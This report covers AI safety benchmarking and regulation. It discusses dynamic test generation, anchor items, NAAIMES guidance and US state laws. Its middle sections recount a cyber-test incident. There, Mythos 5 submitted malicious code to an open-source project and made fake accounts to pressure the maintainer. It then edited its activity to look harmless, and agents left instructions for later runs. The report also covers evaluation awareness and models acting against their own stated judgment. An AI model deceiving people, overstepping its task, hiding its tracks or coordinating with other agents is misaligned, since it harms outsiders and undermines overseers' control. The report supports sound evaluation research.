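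2. **Update the risk categories.** The model splits each clause into separate risks and works down a four-level tree, from broad categories to narrow ones, looking for a match. Another check searches the whole tree for duplicates. In the first round, 31 clauses led to the 21 new categories.
3. **Generate and criticize prompts.** GPT-5.4-mini drafts eight prompts per category, each in the style of a random persona to vary the wording. The larger GPT-5.4 criticizes the drafts and GPT-5.4-mini rewrites them. The pipeline keeps five, adds versions that appeal to authority, and has a Qwen model translate them.
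4. **Judge the responses.** GPT-5.4-mini gives 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive answer and 0 for full compliance.

To find out whether the new prompts were harder, Naphade ran the old and new English sets on the same 14 models with the same judge. The average score was 0.06 lower on the new set. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, whose filters blocked every prompt, scored 1.00 on both sets. The average drop for the other 12 models was about 0.07.

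The average also covers large differences between models. Kimi K2's score fell from 0.81 to 0.62, moving it from second to seventh among the 12, while Claude Haiku 4.5's barely changed. Opus 4.8's perfect score also depends on the setup, since in Franco's tests it responded to 91 percent of the attack attempts.

*AIR-BENCH Live* uses GPT-5.4 models to write and criticize the prompts and to judge the responses, and uses another model family only for translation. If the GPT-5.4 models fail to recognize some kind of harm, they will probably leave it out of the prompts and also miss it in the responses. The paper lists the single judge as a possible source of bias. Adding a second judge from another company would be an inexpensive way to check the scores, but it would not check the choice of prompts.

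This pipeline doesn't control how hard the new prompts are, because the critic checks their wording and not how models respond to them. *SSP-Bench*, from September 2026, does measure difficulty. Its generator bases safety prompts on a database of documented AI incidents, so each prompt has a source outside the tested models. A draft is kept only if it fits the intended kind of test, its source supports its label, and its quality is good enough. Two people reviewed 200 of the safety items, and both of their labels matched the benchmark's on 93.5 percent.

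Three small open models answer every draft prompt to set the difficulty. The generator aims for harder prompts in the next round if these models do too well, and easier ones if they do too badly. A separate panel of models, ranging from very small to large, then answers the candidate prompts. Based on item response theory, a selection program favors prompts on which the panel models disagree. The final ranking includes newer models that had no part in the selection.

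The designers ran the pipeline three times and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for reversed orders. The average for safety was about 0.93. Replacing the three small models with stronger ones gave a similar figure, so the ranking doesn't seem to depend much on which models set the difficulty.

Agreement with an existing static ranking was near zero (τ = −0.016), mostly because that ranking averaged seven tests of whether models refuse harmful requests with two tests of whether their output contains harmful language. With only the seven refusal tests, τ rose to 0.670. New prompts alone would not have fixed the disagreement caused by combining the two kinds of test.

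Individual models' scores still changed a lot. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 93.8 percent on the static tests to 51.7 percent on the new ones, while Qwen3.5-27B rose from 85.6 to 99.1 percent. Because the selection favors difficult prompts, 51.7 percent is not an estimate of how often Llama refuses harmful requests in general.

*SafetyQuizzer* (Shi, Jing and colleagues, 2025) keeps its Chinese-language safety questions fresh by building in news events. Models declined far fewer of these questions than those in other benchmarks, but the attack success rate was comparable, so fewer refusals did not mean more harmful answers.

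### When the score falls and the test has changed

In one experiment by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), GPT-5's safety rate on questions based on the EU AI Act fell from 72.50 to 36.36 percent over successive rounds. After each round, one AI agent studied the model's failures and another wrote new questions aimed at them. The rate fell because the questions got harder, not because GPT-5 changed, though *AgenticEval* describes the result as a decline in model safety. The final scores also aren't comparable between models, because each model faced questions aimed at its own weak spots.

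Developers usually release a new model at about the same time that testers renew the benchmark. Suppose an old model scored 90 percent on last year's edition and its successor scores 80 percent on this year's. Testers can't tell from these two scores alone whether the new model or the new test caused the drop.

Now suppose the testers kept half of last year's prompts as anchors, items that stay the same in every edition. The old model had scored 90 percent on those too. The new model scores 90 percent on the anchors and 70 percent on the fresh prompts, which averages to 80. The equal anchor scores don't establish that the new model is as safe as the old one, because the anchors have been public for a year and the developer may have trained on them. To compare the two models' safety, the testers need to run the old model on the fresh prompts.

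| Old model's score on the fresh prompts | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 70% | The fresh prompts are harder, and the two models are about equally safe |
| 90% | The new model is worse, and its familiarity with the anchors hid this |

With 100 fresh prompts, the 20-point difference in the bottom row would be clear, but a 5-point difference could easily be due to chance.

*AIR-BENCH Live* used this kind of comparison when it ran old and new prompts on the same models, so its 0.06 can be attributed to the prompts. The comparison only works while the old model is still available, and companies retire models. *EvalSafetyGap* calls for panels of models locked to particular versions, which would help. It also calls for attack budgets fixed in advance, so that an attacker's extra persistence isn't mistaken for a change in the model.

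That survey proposes a remedy of stable anchors, hidden fresh items and dated releases, but each part has drawbacks. Anchors become less trustworthy each year they stay in use, and testers who replace them lose the link to earlier editions. Outside auditors can't inspect hidden items, and the items don't stay fully hidden because testing a commercial model usually means sending the prompts to the developer's servers. Testers would need to retire items after use and pay people to write and check replacements.

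Dating each release is the easiest part. The date shows which edition a score belongs to, but comparing scores across two editions still requires running the same models on both.

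## How laboratories and governments are trying to standardize testing

Scores from two testers are comparable only if both ran, scored and reported their tests in compatible ways. In November 2024, Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the US and the European Union set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a network of government institutes, to work on this. After a meeting in San Diego in 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), with the UK as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name leaves out the word "safety", and the Network's first guidance is mostly about measuring what models can do.

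### The Network's first guidance

That guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), came out in July. It is for third-party evaluators who run existing tests and let a program, often a judge model, score them. The Network advises them to:

- decide what they want to measure before choosing a benchmark, and read some of its items
- check whether the benchmark is saturated or contaminated
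- compare the judge model's scores with human ratings on a representative sample
- run several trials per item and report the uncertainty
- keep full logs, including the model version, its settings and whether its safeguards were on

Recording the safeguards would help readers interpret results like the filtered models' perfect scores in *AIR-BENCH Live*.

The Network also distinguishes between comparable scoring and comparable test conditions. Evaluators should always score every model's responses by the same rules, but they may vary the prompts and settings when they want to find the most each model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may work badly on another.

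Evaluators who adjust their prompts this way should not report results on the items they used to make the adjustments. As a rough starting point, the Network suggests using a handful of items for exploration, 70 to 80 percent for tuning and 20 to 30 percent for the final test. On a safety benchmark, this split would make the final result less precise. A quarter of AdvBench's prompts is 130. If all 130 responses were harmless, evaluators could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the harm rate was below about 2.3 percent, compared with 0.57 percent for the full set, and even that assumes the prompts are independent. The Network notes that the absolute number of items matters more than the percentages.

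Much of safety evaluation is outside the document's scope. It excludes red-teaming, tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, and tests of how a model tends to behave. It also excludes agents, which raise further questions about how reliably they act, how to design the software that connects them to tools, and how to set up the sandbox, the isolated environment that keeps their actions away from other systems. The Network refers evaluators to other publications for these. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) names agents as a focus of the Network's next guidance. (UK AISI is the UK AI Security Institute.)

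### What developers report

Developers usually publish their own test results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model, but they have no common testing method. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, attributes the differences in method partly to developers' resources, the capabilities they expect a model to have and how they plan to deploy it.

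Some results would be hard to compare even if every developer wanted to. For example, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 includes a score based on the model's internal activity, which outsiders can't measure in a closed model. Readers can use the score to compare Anthropic's models with each other, but not to compare Mythos 5.2 with a model from OpenAI.

A safety case may be a better way to use such results. UK AISI defines it as a structured argument that an AI system is safe in a particular training or deployment context. OpenAI introduced safety cases in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), along with reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* had disclosed preliminary evidence that the company's upcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" cybersecurity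 level in its risk framework.

A safety case requires developers to connect each test result to a claim. If a developer cites 100 test runs without an attack as evidence that an agent won't attack outsiders, reviewers can ask whether the agent had the means to attack, whether it had detected that it was being tested, and what would stop it if the argument were wrong. Two developers could still cite different tests, so safety cases don't make their scores comparable.

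### A cyber test that reached real people

Two days after UK AISI announced the Network's guidance, an agent in one of its tests began acting against real people. UK AISI was comparing an old cyber range (a simulated network in which an agent practices hacking) with a new one, in 122 runs across seven models. It had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and given the agents live internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would.

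UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on). It submitted malicious code to a public open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it. When someone publicly challenged the code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

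The behavior started on July 25. UK AISI's security team noticed it on July 28 because data was leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from, and stopped all the runs within an hour. Nobody had built real-time monitoring for the test.

The test itself was part of the cause, because in a number of runs a misconfigured prompt made the task look impossible to the agent unless it went out of scope. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. UK AISI had not told them to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told.

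Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports the behavior in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or 21 percent. That is a poor estimate of how often the model would do this in a fresh test, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

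UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on October 1 that it could resume most of its testing, after three changes:

- **Internet access.** Staff now have to justify internet access for each evaluation, and have finer control over what an agent can reach.
- **Monitoring.** Monitors watch each evaluation as it runs and can flag or block actions that are out of scope.
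- **Test design.** Designers assume that a capable model may exceed its task, and check that the intended solution works.

### Realism and containment

Removing internet access, the first of these changes, can make an agent look less dangerous than it is, because real attackers have the whole internet. But an agent with everything an attacker has could carry out a real attack during the test. The Network's guidance recommends disabling internet access where it isn't essential, mainly to stop models from looking up answers. Evaluators can reasonably disagree about whether it is essential for a hacking test.

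Telling a model that its environment is simulated doesn't contain it either. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One evaluation partner had built all four tests. Anthropic's first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four cases, so finding such incidents afterwards is no substitute for preventing them. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI has also said it will review outside testers' requests for internet access and the conditions for stopping a test.

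Evaluators can instead simulate the internet, with another model generating the responses of websites and tools. This protects people outside the test, but the simulation has to be convincing. Even an ordinary sandbox can reveal information about the people running it. In an experiment that UK AISI published in April 2026, an agent inside one worked out the organization's name and the identity of one of its staff, despite countermeasures.

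### Replaying the incident

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used a simulated internet to find out why the model had attacked. All six researchers work at UK AISI, so the institute was investigating its own incident, but Anthropic did a separate analysis and the nonprofit METR is due to review the case.

An agent on a long task periodically replaces its working history with a summary. The team took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then either let the model continue the task or asked it about the situation.

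After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every observed sample, even with all 16 additions. After the team added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 percent.

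Five of the six other models in this experiment also frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would cause harm. But when the team asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between the models' answers and actions was clear in only three of the seven. This is still a serious problem for any safety test made up of questions, because Mythos 5 could have answered a benchmark question about this attack correctly and carried it out anyway.

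The team also built a broader test of 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a target that was in scope and outsiders who were not. They ran eight models through it and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason the model gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 60% | Practical barriers |
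| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0% | Practical barriers |

System cards don't provide this sort of comparison between developers. The comparison also shows that a score alone can mean little. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 held back mostly because the attack looked impractical. A more capable model with the same tendencies might have attacked, and OpenAI's two later models did attack more often.

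### Models that recognize the test

Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5. Better training may explain the improvement, but so may evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change its behavior. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2 percent of runs, although it correctly identified the purpose 45 percent of the time when the team asked afterwards. The newer models mentioned the possibility much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they can't confidently attribute the fall in attacks to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about the explanation.

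Simulation awareness can bias a test in the other direction. A model that thinks it is being tested for good behavior may behave better than usual, but one that thinks only that the websites are fake may attack because it expects no one to get hurt, which makes it look worse. In 89 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32 percent may not reflect what it would do on the real internet. The attacks were still outside its instructions, and Mythos 5 had also wrongly called its targets simulated during the real incident. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even when the model says that nothing is real.

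Anthropic's investigators measure evaluation awareness with tools that read a model's internal states, and a judge model scores how strongly awareness of being tested shaped what the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the results from the Mythos 5.2 system card. For Mythos 5.2, awareness was connected to a concrete choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

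cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. This matters a great deal for the score. Suppose an audit of 100 transcripts finds no misconduct, and awareness shaped a choice in 43 of them. If awareness prevented misconduct every time, the rate without it would have been 43 percent. If it never did, the rate would have been zero. To narrow that range, evaluators would have to run the same scenarios with and without the cues that give the test away.

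The best evidence from 2026 shows that awareness of being tested is common and rising in Anthropic's recent models, but it does not show how many points this awareness adds to a safety score. The Network asks evaluators to report awareness when a model expresses it, and warns that a model may recognize a test without saying so.

### What is voluntary and what is law

UK AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models. In September 2026, the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, report that the institute regained access after 17 days. In November, *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), a UK parliamentary report, listed ten gaps in the country's approach, including the lack of a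 legal power to make companies share models, of independent verification of safety claims, and of safety evidence before release.

UK AISI's plan, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), does not mandate any practices, though they could later inform formal standards. The US framework for testing models' hacking ability is also voluntary. President Trump ordered it on June 2, and officials completed it by early August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*).

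Many developers' safety policies also began as voluntary promises. Sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish one, and twelve companies had done so by the time METR published *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). California and New York have since turned parts of this practice into law (*New York RAISE Act*, 2026, from the trade publication The Paypers), as has Illinois (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026, from the law firm Morrison Foerster).

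| Law | Takes effect | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Undergo annual independent audits from 2028 |

None of these duties requires a particular test. Developers can largely choose their own evaluations, but by law they must disclose their approach or, in Illinois, let auditors examine it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more specific about method. NAAIMES notes that it requires evaluations to be reproducible and to have internal and external validity, but many different tests could meet those requirements.

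### Whether to fix a common standard now

The main argument for a common standard is accountability. If developers choose their own tests, they can choose ones that their models pass, and regulators can't easily tell whether a model passed because it is safe or because the test was lenient. Auditors in Illinois will also need a standard to audit against. Shared software makes a standard more feasible. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several national institutes and independent evaluators already use Inspect, UK AISI's free evaluation framework, and suggest that it could become the industry standard.

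The argument against fixing a test early is that tests go out of date quickly. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", UK AISI's simulated attack on a small and weakly defended company network. UK AISI then built a series of harder ranges. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December, two OpenAI models had solved the hardest of these in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt at it. A law that required "The Last Ones" would already be mandating a test that no longer separates the leading models.

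Developers would also optimize for any test that determined whether they could release a model. They could do so without cheating, by training on similar scenarios, and a model that had seen many of these might recognize the official test more easily.

An early standard can also lock in bad practice. Before July 2026, tests of hacking ability were commonly run with live internet access and with filters disabled, and a standard written that spring might well have required both.

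These objections apply mostly to standardizing the prompts and scenarios. They apply much less to common rules for reporting the model version, the safeguards, the number of trials, the judge's error rate and any signs of evaluation awareness. Those rules would stay useful after the scenarios changed. Some details would have to remain private. In a post that UK AISI summarizes, Canada's AI safety institute argues for openness about aims and methods while withholding dangerous datasets and working jailbreaks. Regulators could require this reporting now and leave the choice of scenarios to testers who can replace them quickly.
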